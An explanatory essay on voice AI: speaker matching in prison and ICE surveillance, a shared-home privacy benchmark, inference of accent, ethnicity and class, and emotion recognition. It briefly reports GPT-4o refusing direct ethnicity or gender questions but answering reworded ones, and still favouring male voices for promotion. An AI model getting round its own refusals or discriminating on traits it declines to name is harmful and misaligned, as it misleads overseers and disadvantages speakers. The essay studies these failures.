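Prison phone companies were interested in voice matching long before chatbots could process speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, traces the idea to a 2010 patent application by GTL, one of these companies. Another GTL patent describes disconnecting unauthorised callers automatically.

In July 2026 the Texas company LEO Technologies launched Verus Voice AI, which monitors prison calls for inmates using someone else's personal identification number. Stan (2026) compared the company's press release with its product page in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*. LEO promises in the press release that qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it, while on the product page it offers to check any recording of a voice against every stored conversation at once.

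Verification checks whether a caller is the inmate who owns the number. Searching every conversation for a voice carries the same risk of false matches as comparing it with ten thousand voices, but on a larger scale. A reviewer who receives a hundred plausible matches may not be able to tell which are false.

In prison, even the simple check can harm people by wrongly rejecting them. The same error at a bank delays Dana by a few minutes, but here it makes an inmate who used the correct number look like a cheat. If inmates made 5,000 honest calls a day and the system wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would raise 50 false alarms daily. These calls are also the sort of noisy telephone audio that most research neglects.

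US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is exploring a broader system that would combine voice matching with video analysis and detention records to reconstruct what detainees have been doing (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). According to Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, ICE would build voice profiles from calls already in its archives, including the voices of people outside who answered. When a prospective contractor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it hadn't specified a period. ICE was requesting information from vendors, not making a purchase, and the request closed on October 29.

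A sister who picked up the phone two years ago never enrolled in anything. That is the clearest difference from bank login, where Dana chooses to enrol, gets something in return and can go back to a password. Bank login has its own problems, mostly because of voice cloning. Asking callers to repeat a fresh phrase gives some protection against a replayed recording. Ren and colleagues found that software can check the speaker and the words together with nearly 99% accuracy on clean audiobook speech, but a cloned voice can read out a fresh phrase too.

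To produce minutes, meeting software only needs to work out where one person stops and another begins, a task called diarization. The labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" are enough for that, and the software can discard the voiceprints when the meeting ends. People often want real names in the minutes, which somebody has to supply, for instance through the short reference clips that OpenAI's transcription tool accepts. Diarization depends on very short stretches of speech, where voiceprints are least reliable, so the software will likely misattribute some remarks.

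Training ChatGPT to refuse to identify speakers can keep that ability from people without voice-matching software or a contract for it, such as a stalker with a voicemail. It does not stop a prison or an immigration agency from using its own software.

### Keeping a secret in a shared home

A model can follow some privacy rules only if it can tell voices apart. Suppose someone tells a smart speaker in a shared kitchen, "I'm worried about my upcoming medical results." That evening, a flatmate asks the device whether anyone in the flat has been worried about their health. An assistant that can't distinguish the two voices must either reveal the worry to the flatmate or withhold it from the person who confided it.

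*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this situation. It has 7,107 examples in English and Chinese, totalling about 33 hours of audio, mostly with synthetic voices. In each dialogue a speaker reveals something, and later either the same speaker or another one asks about it. At the easiest of three levels, the speaker says not to tell anyone, and the model should refuse to reveal the information, whoever asks. At the next, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model should answer only that speaker. At the hardest, the speaker gives no instruction, and the model has to infer that the information is private.

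The table gives accuracy on the English examples. For comparison, the top row gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash when it received text with correct speaker labels and no audio.

| Model | Tell nobody | Tell only the owner, as instructed | Tell only the owner, without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled text | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, audio | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
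| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

At the two harder levels, a model that shared the information with everyone, or with no one, would be right about half the time. Kimi-Audio and the other open models did no better. They could follow a conversation between two people well enough, though. When one speaker stated a harmless fact and another asked about it, Kimi-Audio answered correctly 91.9% of the time.

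Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is common sense rather than voice processing, because scores fall when the model has to judge what is private without being told. I think their own comparison suggests the opposite, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With labelled text, the model lost only three points between the second level and the third. With audio, it scored 22 points lower than with text at the second level and 30 points lower at the third. The model seems able to recognise private information but often unable to track which speaker it belongs to.

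Training helped a good deal. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on about 4,000 hours of similar dialogues, mixed with over 1,500 hours of ordinary speech tasks to preserve its general ability. The resulting model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at all three levels in English and kept nearly all of that ability. A version trained only on the privacy dialogues got markedly worse at other tasks, such as transcription.

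The test's use of synthetic voices reading invented secrets is an obvious weakness, so 18 volunteers recorded 586 of the utterances. On those recordings, the fine-tuned model scored 87.7% and 80.3% at the two harder levels in English, while Kimi-Audio without the training stayed near 50%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy at the second level fell from 83.9% to 77.5% when the second speaker sounded like the first, which is a concern for relatives who live together and have similar voices.

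The assistant can do this without knowing anyone's name. It only has to judge whether the person asking is the one who spoke earlier, which OpenAI's 2024 rule against naming speakers doesn't forbid. A model that had learned to deny that it can tell voices apart at all could protect the secret only by also keeping it from its owner. A separate matching component could pass the language model a label for each voice, much as in the labelled-text comparison. Wang and colleagues object that outside checks either require every user to register first or separate each person's history from the others', which undermines a shared assistant. Temporary labels like those in meeting software might avoid registration, but they would still include the matcher's errors, and matching is harder in a kitchen, where commands are short, there is background noise and the microphone is on the far side of the room.

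## Inferring ethnicity, accent and social background

A model may be able to identify a caller's accent from a voicemail even if it can't identify the caller. An accent is a pattern in the sound, such as how the speaker forms certain vowels, whether "th" comes out as "t", and where the pitch rises. Ethnicity has no sound pattern of its own, so a model can only guess it from what the accent suggests about the speaker's upbringing.

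Software can recognise an accent from little more than a voiceprint. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) feeds the 192-number voiceprints of ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-matching system, into a small neural network that gives a probability for each accent on a list. With several clips of one speaker, the method averages the probabilities and picks the accent with the highest average. *SPARC* (2026), a collection of speech for research on speakers, used an automatic classifier that covers 16 varieties of English. The classifier labelled more than three quarters of the speakers as North American, and no other variety exceeded 6%, so the collection uses only two labels, North American and other. Human annotators agreed with 88% of these labels in a balanced sample of 50 recordings, where guessing would give about 50%.

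A broad accent label is therefore fairly reliable, but inferring ethnicity from it is a further step. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 belong to ethnic group G. Seventy of them speak with accent A, and so do 90 of the other 900 residents because they grew up on the same streets. Even a model that recognises accent A perfectly would pick out 160 people, of whom 70, or 44%, belong to G. If half the town belonged to G and each group's rate of accent A stayed the same, the figure for the same model would be 87.5%.

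### One man, three dialects

People also judge a speaker's background from their speech and treat them accordingly, which is known as linguistic profiling. The best-known experiment is by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*. John Baugh, who is African American, grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and can speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Standard American English. He phoned landlords around San Francisco who had advertised apartments, calling each one three times, once per dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He opened every call with the same sentence but gave a different name and return number with each dialect.

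The table gives the share of calls that ended with an appointment to view the apartment.

| Area | White residents | African American Vernacular English | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
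| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

Standard American English worked about equally well everywhere, while the other two dialects did worse in whiter areas. Baugh knew the purpose of the experiment, and the pseudonyms may have had some effect, but neither seems likely to explain the gap of more than 40 points in Woodside.

In a second experiment, 421 Stanford students heard Baugh's three voices and 20 other speakers say nearly the same opening line. For each voice, they chose one of three ethnic groups and one of two genders, so random guessing would be right a sixth of the time. At least four in five answers for each of Baugh's voices matched the dialect, identifying the speaker as an African American man, a Latino man or a White man.

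These answers were correct about dialect, but two of the three were wrong about Baugh's ethnicity, and a listener with a better ear would have made the same mistakes. Baugh was switching dialects on purpose, but an African American who grew up speaking only the standard dialect would mislead listeners without trying. Purnell and colleagues point out that speakers learn the features of a dialect, so genetics can't predict those features.

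A voice may give no clue to the speaker's ethnicity. In a 1991 housing case, the government argued that a man's voice had revealed his race over an intercom. The judge had heard the man testify and could tell only, from an occasional word, that he came from Brooklyn.

GPT-4o's accuracy in guessing ethnicity from a voice varied widely between groups. The Princeton team that tested its recognition of famous voices, He and colleagues, took ten clips from each of seven ethnic groups, using the speakers' own descriptions of their ethnicity. The model refused plain requests but answered some reworded ones. Of the answers it gave, 91.3% were correct for Black speakers, 61.5% for White speakers, 40% for Hispanic speakers and 7.1% for Asian speakers. It never correctly identified a Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern speaker.

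The samples were tiny, with only about 13 answers behind the figure for White speakers, and 91.3% is only a sensitivity. Still, the order makes sense if GPT-4o was relying on dialect. Many Black Americans speak a recognisable variety of English. The category "Asian, South Asian or Asian American" could include a student just arrived from Seoul and a Californian whose grandparents came from Gujarat, who don't share an accent.

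### From dialect to country of origin

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees makes a similar two-step inference about asylum seekers. Its software estimates a person's dialect from a recording and uses that to suggest a country of origin, according to a 2020 article from FIfF, a German association of computer professionals. The office uses the result to help decide who may stay. FIfF objected that no studies had shown that the software worked.

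Even if software recognised dialects perfectly, inferring nationality from them would remain uncertain, because dialects cross borders and families move between countries. A Syrian who grew up in Lebanon may well speak a Lebanese dialect, and correctly identifying it could then count against the person's true account of their nationality. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional law, warns that the software's reputation as neutral and objective hides risks to individual rights, and that information about such systems has become harder to get. That makes a result difficult to challenge. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, calls the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful, though that assessment also covers software for reading phones and analysing applications.

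### Education, income and class

Education, income and social class aren't directly audible either, so a model has to infer them from accent, delivery and word choice. Wang and colleagues tested this with HearSay, the benchmark on which open models did so well at identifying gender. It has 22,064 clips and covers age, gender, health, weight, education, income, social stratum and accent.

Most of the recordings come from public lectures. An AI agent built a profile of each speaker from official biographies and public records. The researchers kept only facts that those sources stated outright and checked them by hand. For traits such as weight and health, they added clips from existing datasets. They told 13 models to ignore the words and judge one trait at a time from the sound. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers and counted every refusal as wrong.

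In the table, chance means picking at random from equally common categories, and the average covers all 13 models.

| Trait | Categories | Chance | Average | Best model | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 7 | 14.3% | 26.6% | 54.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 |
| Education | 4 | 25.0% | 13.3% | 58.3% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 1 |
| Income | 3 | 33.3% | 23.1% | 61.2% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 4 |
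| Social stratum | 3 | 33.3% | 26.2% | 47.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3 |

Wang and colleagues report that models guess most traits from audio better than chance, but this result uses only the best model for each trait. On average, the models beat chance on only one of these four traits, accent.

Refusals explain part of the low accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 46% of the income questions, so its 34.6% accuracy overall means it was right on about 64% of the clips it answered. But Qwen2-Audio refused nothing and still scored only 11.5% on education, less than half of what random choice would give. The prompt asked for a category without listing the options, so an answer such as "well educated" was probably marked wrong even for someone with a doctorate.

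The high scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did best on education and income but got only 8.0% on social stratum, even though it refused almost none of those questions. A model that could infer social background from a voice should do reasonably well on all three. Its default answers may have happened to match the labels for education and income but not those for social stratum.

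Wang and colleagues tested for such defaults. They gave each model empty audio, noted which category it named most often, and checked how often it named the same category with a real voice. The stronger models moved well away from their defaults. For MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio, the answers on social traits such as income hardly changed with a real voice.

But MERaLiON came second on income, with 51.7%, so more than half of the clips may carry the label it favours. If so, always guessing that label would score above 50%, rather than the 33% expected if the three income levels were equally common, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash beat that guess by only about ten points. Moving away from a default answer doesn't prove skill either, because the new answers may be just as wrong.

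The explanations for some correct answers are not reassuring. One model put a speaker in a lower social stratum because of "a noticeable accent and a less polished pronunciation". Another inferred low income from a rough, slightly breathy voice, and would presumably do the same for a well-off speaker whose voice was rough from heavy smoking.

### Do the models hear the speaker or the recording?

Lectures are an odd source for studying class. A professor at a well-funded conference may have a better microphone than a community organiser in a church hall, and a model could respond to the recording conditions rather than the speaker's voice. Everyone in the lecture clips also had enough standing to be invited to speak and have a biography published.

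The models may also have recognised some of the speakers. HearSay's labels come from public biographies, and the lecture videos may have been in the models' training data. A model that recognises a well-known economist's voice could recall the economist's doctorate without inferring anything from how the economist talks. Testing transcripts alone doesn't rule this out, since the clue is the voice. This explanation doesn't apply to all the accent clips. Some evidently come from people reading a set passage, because the models' explanations quote the same few words from it.

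*AudioPrivacy* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check, using a Chinese dataset of 227 hours of audio that 1,000 people recorded at home on their own phones. Participants recorded themselves talking, singing, coughing, laughing, clapping and walking. The researchers labelled 11 traits, including which of seven regions of China each person came from and which of five levels of education they had reached. They trained models on 800 speakers, used another 100 to adjust them, and tested them on the remaining 100.

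Their score measures how far a model improves on always naming the most common category:

gain = 1 − (1 − F) / (1 − F₀)

F is the model's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight, and F₀ is the macro F1 from always naming the most common category. A perfect model scores 100%. A score of zero is slightly below chance, because always giving one answer does badly on this measure. Random answers would score about 11% with seven equally common regions and about 14% with five equally common education levels.

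Without further training, three audio language models scored between 0% and 4.4% at inferring a speaker's region from speech, and zero at inferring education. Fine-tuning the smallest, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, raised its scores a good deal.

| Trait | Gain from speech | Gain from claps and footsteps |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.9% | 31.5% |
| Region | 41.3% | 34.5% |
| Education | 28.4% | 16.5% |

The score for gender falls steeply when there is no voice to hear, as one would expect of a trait that affects the voice, but the score for region hardly falls. An older type of model in the same study, trained separately on each kind of audio, even scored higher on region from claps and footsteps (32.7%) than from speech (27.8%).

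A clap has no accent, so the models must have picked up something else that varies by region, perhaps the phones, the floors or the size of the rooms. He, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a privacy leak, and someone with access to a hacked phone could exploit it. But it also means that much of the 41.3% may have little to do with how people speak. Participants also chose their own topics, so what they said could have helped the models.

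### High scores for invented people

*The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from HearSay's, reports much higher figures for social background. It first tested accent, using volunteers' recordings and simple requests. Four audio models were right 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, which fits the other evidence that accent is audible.

The researchers had no recordings of real people labelled by income, education and social stratum, so they invented 80 individuals. Experts searched public audio for sounds typical of particular jobs, incomes and so on. The researchers randomly assigned these sounds to speakers from a public speech collection and joined the clips with editing and voice conversion. A second set has 40 characters from American TV dramas, whose traits the experts labelled after watching the series.

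The team's best system paired an audio model with a text model that suggested what to listen for and checked the answers. On the invented people, it scored 87.5 out of 100 for income, 86.7 for education and 89.2 for social stratum. The scoring gave partial credit for near misses on income or stratum and for partly right answers on education, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers.

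Most of that success didn't require hearing the voice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only a transcript and written descriptions of the sounds, scored 83.5 for income, 82.7 for education and 81.9 for social stratum, four to eight points below the full system. For accent, it scored 23.4, 55 points below the full system's 78.8.

The researchers also asked 50 people to profile three of the invented individuals. The volunteers scored 85.3 for income and 88.0 for social stratum, but only 30.7 for accent. An expert created each individual by picking clips that seemed to fit, for example, a wealthy life, so the score measures whether people and models share the expert's associations. The individuals have no real income to check the answers against. The TV characters have the same problem, and an actor may also be putting on the accent.

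### Acting on a trait without naming it

The landlords in Purnell and colleagues' study didn't need to say what they thought of Baugh's background. A landlord can tell a caller that the apartment is taken, and the caller may never suspect discrimination. A language model can likewise treat a speaker differently because of their voice without saying so, and training it to refuse questions about race or gender doesn't prevent that.

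Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse certain kinds of request, such as being asked for the speaker's gender. Asking whether to promote the speaker isn't a request the model was trained to refuse, but the audio is still part of the input. Whatever the model has learned to associate with a high or low voice can affect whether it answers "yes" or "no", even if the model never puts the speaker in a category.

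In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o refused to say whether any of the 43 synthetic voices was male or female when asked directly. Yet in the construction-worker test, it favoured the male voices for promotion, by 65% to 34.8%.

With so few voices, that gap is suggestive at best. If gender made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The researchers repeated the experiment with a job selling makeup, expecting the model to favour women if it was matching voices to stereotypes. It recommended nine of the 20 male voices (45%) and six of the 23 female ones (26%). A gap like that would arise by chance about 22% of the time.

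Other variants showed a smaller difference or none. When GPT-4o had to recommend either carpenter or housekeeper as a job for each speaker, it chose carpenter for 75% of the male voices and 69.6% of the female ones. When it was asked whether a student giving a presentation sounded confident, it answered yes for all 43 voices. So the bias, if it is real, depends on the task, and a developer who ran only the confidence test would not have detected it.

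In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to offer men a higher salary than women, then played it the same voices asking about a software job. It gave the salary that matched the voice in 42 of 43 cases (97.7%). He and colleagues count this as strong gender bias, but the model was following a discriminatory instruction, so the result is better evidence of ability than of prejudice. GPT-4o had declined to state the gender of these voices, but it could sort them by gender almost perfectly when it expressed the result as a salary.

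The accent study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues showed that a model can treat people differently based on a trait it cannot name.

A developer can look for unequal treatment the way Baugh did with the landlords, by keeping the request the same, changing the voice and comparing the outcomes. A rejected applicant can't do this alone because they have only one voice and one result. A developer needs far more voices than these experiments had. A test would need about 390 male and 390 female voices, preferably of real people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level.

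## Inferring emotion

A researcher can check a guess about a speaker's home region by asking where the speaker grew up. Emotion is harder to check, partly because "this caller is angry" can mean several things:

- **Perceived anger:** the voice sounds angry to people who hear it.
- **Intended anger:** the caller means to sound angry.
- **Felt anger:** the caller is angry.

How a person sounds, how they mean to sound and what they feel often differ. A man shouting over traffic may sound angry without being angry or meaning to sound it, an actor can try to sound angry without feeling any anger, and a furious customer can be icily polite.

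Speech emotion recognition software learns from labelled recordings, and the source of the labels determines which claims about emotion it can support. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. In 24, the label is the emotion the speaker was supposed to express, usually because an actor was told to express it. In nine, it is the emotion listeners heard, and two collections have both kinds of label. The catalogue lists no collection labelled with what the speakers said they felt, so a model trained on any of these recordings has learned about intended or perceived emotion, and using it to infer what a speaker feels requires a further guess.

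Research on faces has the same problem. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) distinguish three questions: how people produce expressions, how well others read feelings from them, and how others react to an expression's appearance regardless of what the person feels. They attribute the confusion between these questions to the assumption that expressions directly reveal feelings. Asking the speaker would at least provide evidence of what they feel, though people misremember their feelings and sometimes hide them.

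### How a recogniser learns and gets its score

The largest collection of natural emotional speech is probably MSP-Podcast, which has over 400 hours of audio, according to *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025). At least five people rate each clip. They choose a main emotion from a list of nine options, including "neutral" and "other", and can add secondary ones such as "annoyed" or "disappointed", as *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) explains. They also rate arousal (how worked up the speaker sounds), valence (how positive or negative) and dominance (how much in control) from 1 to 7. Scales spare raters from choosing between "angry" and "disgusted", but they also lose distinctions, since rage and terror are both negative and high in arousal.

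Raters often disagree about which emotion a voice expresses. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, used a training set in which 15,932 clips, about 19%, had no agreed emotion. Many developers discard such clips, which makes the task easier than it is in real life, but Feng and colleagues kept them.

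1. The raters' votes become shares. If one of five raters hears a voicemail as neutral, two as angry, two as sad and none as happy, the label is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0).
2. A pretrained speech encoder, such as Whisper's, turns up to 15 seconds of audio into vectors. A small network processes these and averages them over time.
3. A text model does much the same with the transcript.
4. A final network takes both averages and gives each emotion a probability.
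5. Training adjusts the system to bring its probabilities closer to the raters' shares.

The distance in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ y_c × ln(y_c / q_c)

Here y_c is the share of raters who chose emotion c and q_c is the system's probability for it. For the voicemail, a system that gives 30% each to neutral, angry and sad and 10% to happy gets a D of about 0.15. A system that gives 97% to angry and 1% to each of the others gets about 1.72. So this kind of training penalises false certainty, even when the system favours one of the raters' two most common choices. A chatbot could still reduce the probabilities to "he's angry" in its reply.

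Agreement also depends on the question. The Finnish project described in *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025) had five native listeners rate the same 2,000 clips. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Compared with the group's most common answer, individual listeners averaged 0.64 for arousal and 0.52 for valence. That fits a common finding in this field: tone is a better guide to how worked up someone is than to whether they are pleased about it, and the words do more to settle the latter.

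Researchers usually score emotion categories with macro F1. For each emotion they compute

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and then take the average. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision for positive predictive value, except that the "truth" here is normally a label from raters or a script. A perfect score on raters' labels would mean that software hears emotion the way those raters do.

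Precision also depends on how common each emotion is in the test data. Feng and colleagues' system was tested on 400 clips for each of eight emotions, but only about 1.7% of the training clips with those eight labels were labelled fear. A recogniser might catch half of all fearful clips and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. On the balanced test, 59% of its "fear" labels would then match the raters' label, but only 15% would with the training data's mix.

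Published scores are also hard to compare. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites a finding that 80.77% of papers using IEMOCAP, a popular collection of acted dialogue, had results that others couldn't reproduce, mainly because researchers had split the recordings into training and test sets differently, often without disclosing how.

### Actors, podcasters and frustrated users

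Feng and colleagues built their system for a contest on MSP-Podcast at the 2025 Interspeech conference. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93 research teams took part. Feng and colleagues finished in the top three with a macro F1 just above 41%. Random guessing would give about 12.5%. The best team in the previous contest, in 2024, reached about 35%, so the field is improving from a low base.

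Emotion recognisers do much better on acted speech than on natural speech. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on each of their speech collections in turn, and it averaged 66.0% on acted speech and 40.1% on natural speech. The table shows how much the results vary between collections. The "before" column gives the best result from five prompts.

| Collection | Speech | Emotions | Before fine-tuning | After |
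|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoV-DB | Acted, English | 5 | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| CREMA-D | Acted, English | 6 | 66.2% | 91.1% |
| EMOVO | Acted, Italian | 7 | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| EmotionTalk | Talk show, Mandarin | 7 | 28.0% | 60.2% |
| BIIC-Podcast | Podcasts, Taiwanese Mandarin | 8 | 20.0% | 41.0% |

Scripted recordings remove most of the difficulty. Actors typically read the same sentence in each emotion, in a quiet room, and try to make the emotion obvious. The script supplies the label, so listeners don't have to agree on one. On a podcast, the speaker may be mildly irritated and amused at once, and there may be music in the background. Some acted collections also have fewer emotions to choose from, which raises the score a model would get by guessing. Acted recordings don't always produce high scores, as EMOVO's low result shows. EMOVO has only 588 clips, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that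 small collections gave the model too little to learn from.

How clearly a voice conveys emotion may depend more on the emotion's intensity than on whether it is acted. *The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) compared spontaneous and posed speech using 1,877 clips from 23 datasets. Listeners rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional, and the two kinds differed acoustically. But when spontaneous speech was emotionally intense, listeners could tell emotions apart in it about as well as in posed speech. A recogniser trained on actors might therefore work on a caller who is screaming but fail on one who is only fed up.

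Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) found this pattern in audio language models in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They wrote 353 questions in neutral and frustrated wording and had a speech synthesiser read each version in a neutral and a frustrated voice. They then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated.

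Seven of the eight models labelled strongly acted anger as frustrated in 73% to 100% of clips. When the wording was neutral, none of the eight labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Human listeners who heard short excerpts applied the label to 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.3%, which is modest but well above the 50% expected from guessing. The models were right on 48% to 50% of the same excerpts.

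The models did react to frustrated words. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, they labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated, despite being told to consider only the tone. The experiment tests whether models hear the same emotion in a voice as people do. It can't show whether either can detect a feeling, because the voices were synthetic and no one was feeling frustrated.

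Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar reliance on words in slightly older models in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* When actors spoke neutrally worded sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various moods, the best model named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding a written transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the audio already contained the same words. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, no model scored above 22.7%, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

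Much of the information about tone reaches the language model. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that in three models with encoders based on Whisper, a simple classifier could recover emotional tone from what the encoder passed on. A fourth model, Phi-4, lost most of this information on clips that used the same words for every emotion. Using the internal representations of two open models, Luo and colleagues could tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one in 67% and 69% of pairs at the encoder, but in only 61% and 54% at the point where the model begins its answer.

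Training can make models use more of this information. In *SpeechSense* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of tone raised the accuracy of audio language models by up to 50 percentage points. Versions given only text had a macro F1 of about 20%, while those given audio reached 53% to 57%. A policy on emotion therefore can't rely on models continuing to miss mild frustration, because developers who want a more sympathetic assistant have good reason to train them to detect it.

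### Do feelings have a common sound?

Better training would make models agree more closely with listeners. Whether listeners' judgments reveal what a speaker feels is a long-running dispute in psychology.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner are prominent defenders of the view that people across cultures recognise the signals of many emotions. *The expression of awe* describes a study in which speakers from five countries tried to convey particular emotions through tone. Listeners in India and the United States reliably identified 12 emotions, and the two groups used the label "awe" in much the same way. Petri Laukka and Hillary Elfenbein's meta-analysis of voice studies also supports recognition across cultures, though people do better with speakers from their own culture (an in-group advantage).

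The advantage varies with cultural distance. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the UK identified the emotion in German laughter about 6% more accurately than listeners in India and Hong Kong. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* gives two explanations. People may try harder with their own group, or each culture may teach its members a slightly different way of expressing the same emotion, like a dialect. The second would be a bigger problem for a model trained mostly on Americans, because group loyalty doesn't affect software, but the model could easily learn only the American dialect.

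Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues put the opposing case in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, their 2019 review of research on faces. They concluded that people express the same emotion differently depending on the culture, the situation and the individual, and that similar facial movements can go with different emotions. People may scowl because they are angry, concentrating or in bright sunlight. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) found that even trained actors vary in how they portray an emotion and don't all use the textbook faces. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, whether people evolved to show an emotion depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

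This side also objects to the usual experiments. When listeners must pick from a short list of emotions, they can arrive by elimination at an answer they would never have given unprompted. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* used this format and found that listeners recognized emotions across cultures, but it notes that the format may inflate scores and that its recordings were performances. The India and US study also used people who had been told what to express, so it is evidence about intended emotion.

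Defenders of common signals have answered by studying natural reactions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded the faces of people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 emotional videos, and asked them what they felt. Average facial reactions to a video predicted average reported feelings very well. This is much stronger evidence than another set of posed clips because it concerns felt emotion. But individuals varied a great deal, so the averages are weaker evidence that a model could infer one person's emotion from a voicemail.

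A vocal cue can be clearly more common among angry callers and still be weak evidence that a particular caller is angry. Suppose 40% of angry callers raise their voices, compared with 20% of other callers. In recordings of 1,000 callers from each group, the difference between 400 and 200 raised voices would be obvious. But if one caller in ten is angry, a caller with a raised voice has only about an 18% chance of being angry, even if the link between anger and raised voices is real and universal.

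The logic of Barrett and colleagues' review also applies to voices. To infer anger from a sound, as from a scowl, it has to be common when people are angry and rare when they aren't. The numbers from face studies don't transfer, and the voice may do better in some respects. Strong arousal affects breathing and muscle tension, which are hard to control while speaking, and the findings of Juslin and colleagues weaken the objection that only posed voices carry recognisable emotions. But their listeners also judged how voices sound. Less research has tested how well people infer what a speaker feels, as opposed to what the voice expresses, and *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* calls for more of it across cultures.

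I think the two sides disagree less about voices than they seem to. Both can accept that people recognise vocal emotion across cultures at rates better than chance, but with many errors. The evidence doesn't support a confident statement about one stranger's feelings based on a few seconds of tone.

### Whose feelings get misread

Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio's best macro F1 was 70.9% on a collection of acted German and 22.3% on one of acted Italian, each with seven emotions. However, comparing collections is a poor way to measure bias against a language, because the recording style, the choice of emotions and the model's training recordings also affect the result. On two collections of acted English, the same model scored 66.2% (CREMA-D) and 7.4%.

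A fairer test would compare groups while keeping everything else the same. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines whether an emotion recogniser that treats men and women equally on one collection of recordings still does so on another. It uses nearly equal numbers of clips from men and women in English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. This matters to buyers because a vendor's fairness test on American podcasts doesn't show whether the software is fair in a call centre in Taipei.

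There is less to go on for accent, age and disability. Zhang and colleagues' catalogue describes collections by language, number of speakers and recording style, but not by any of those three. There are good reasons to expect trouble. Someone who carries the melody of their first language into English may sound curt to native speakers. Age can make a voice rougher or weaker. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and monotonous, which listeners may take for sadness or boredom. (Flat speech can also go with depression, but that is a question about illness.)

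Emotion recognisers are usually scored against labels from human raters, so the scores can miss these errors. If raters label a cheerful man with Parkinson's as sad, a recogniser is marked correct for repeating their mistake and would be marked wrong for detecting his good mood. A test could therefore show equal accuracy for people with and without the disease even if the software regularly misjudged those who have it. The same problem arises when raters hear women as more emotional than men, or misjudge speakers from another culture. Finding these errors requires asking the speakers what they felt.

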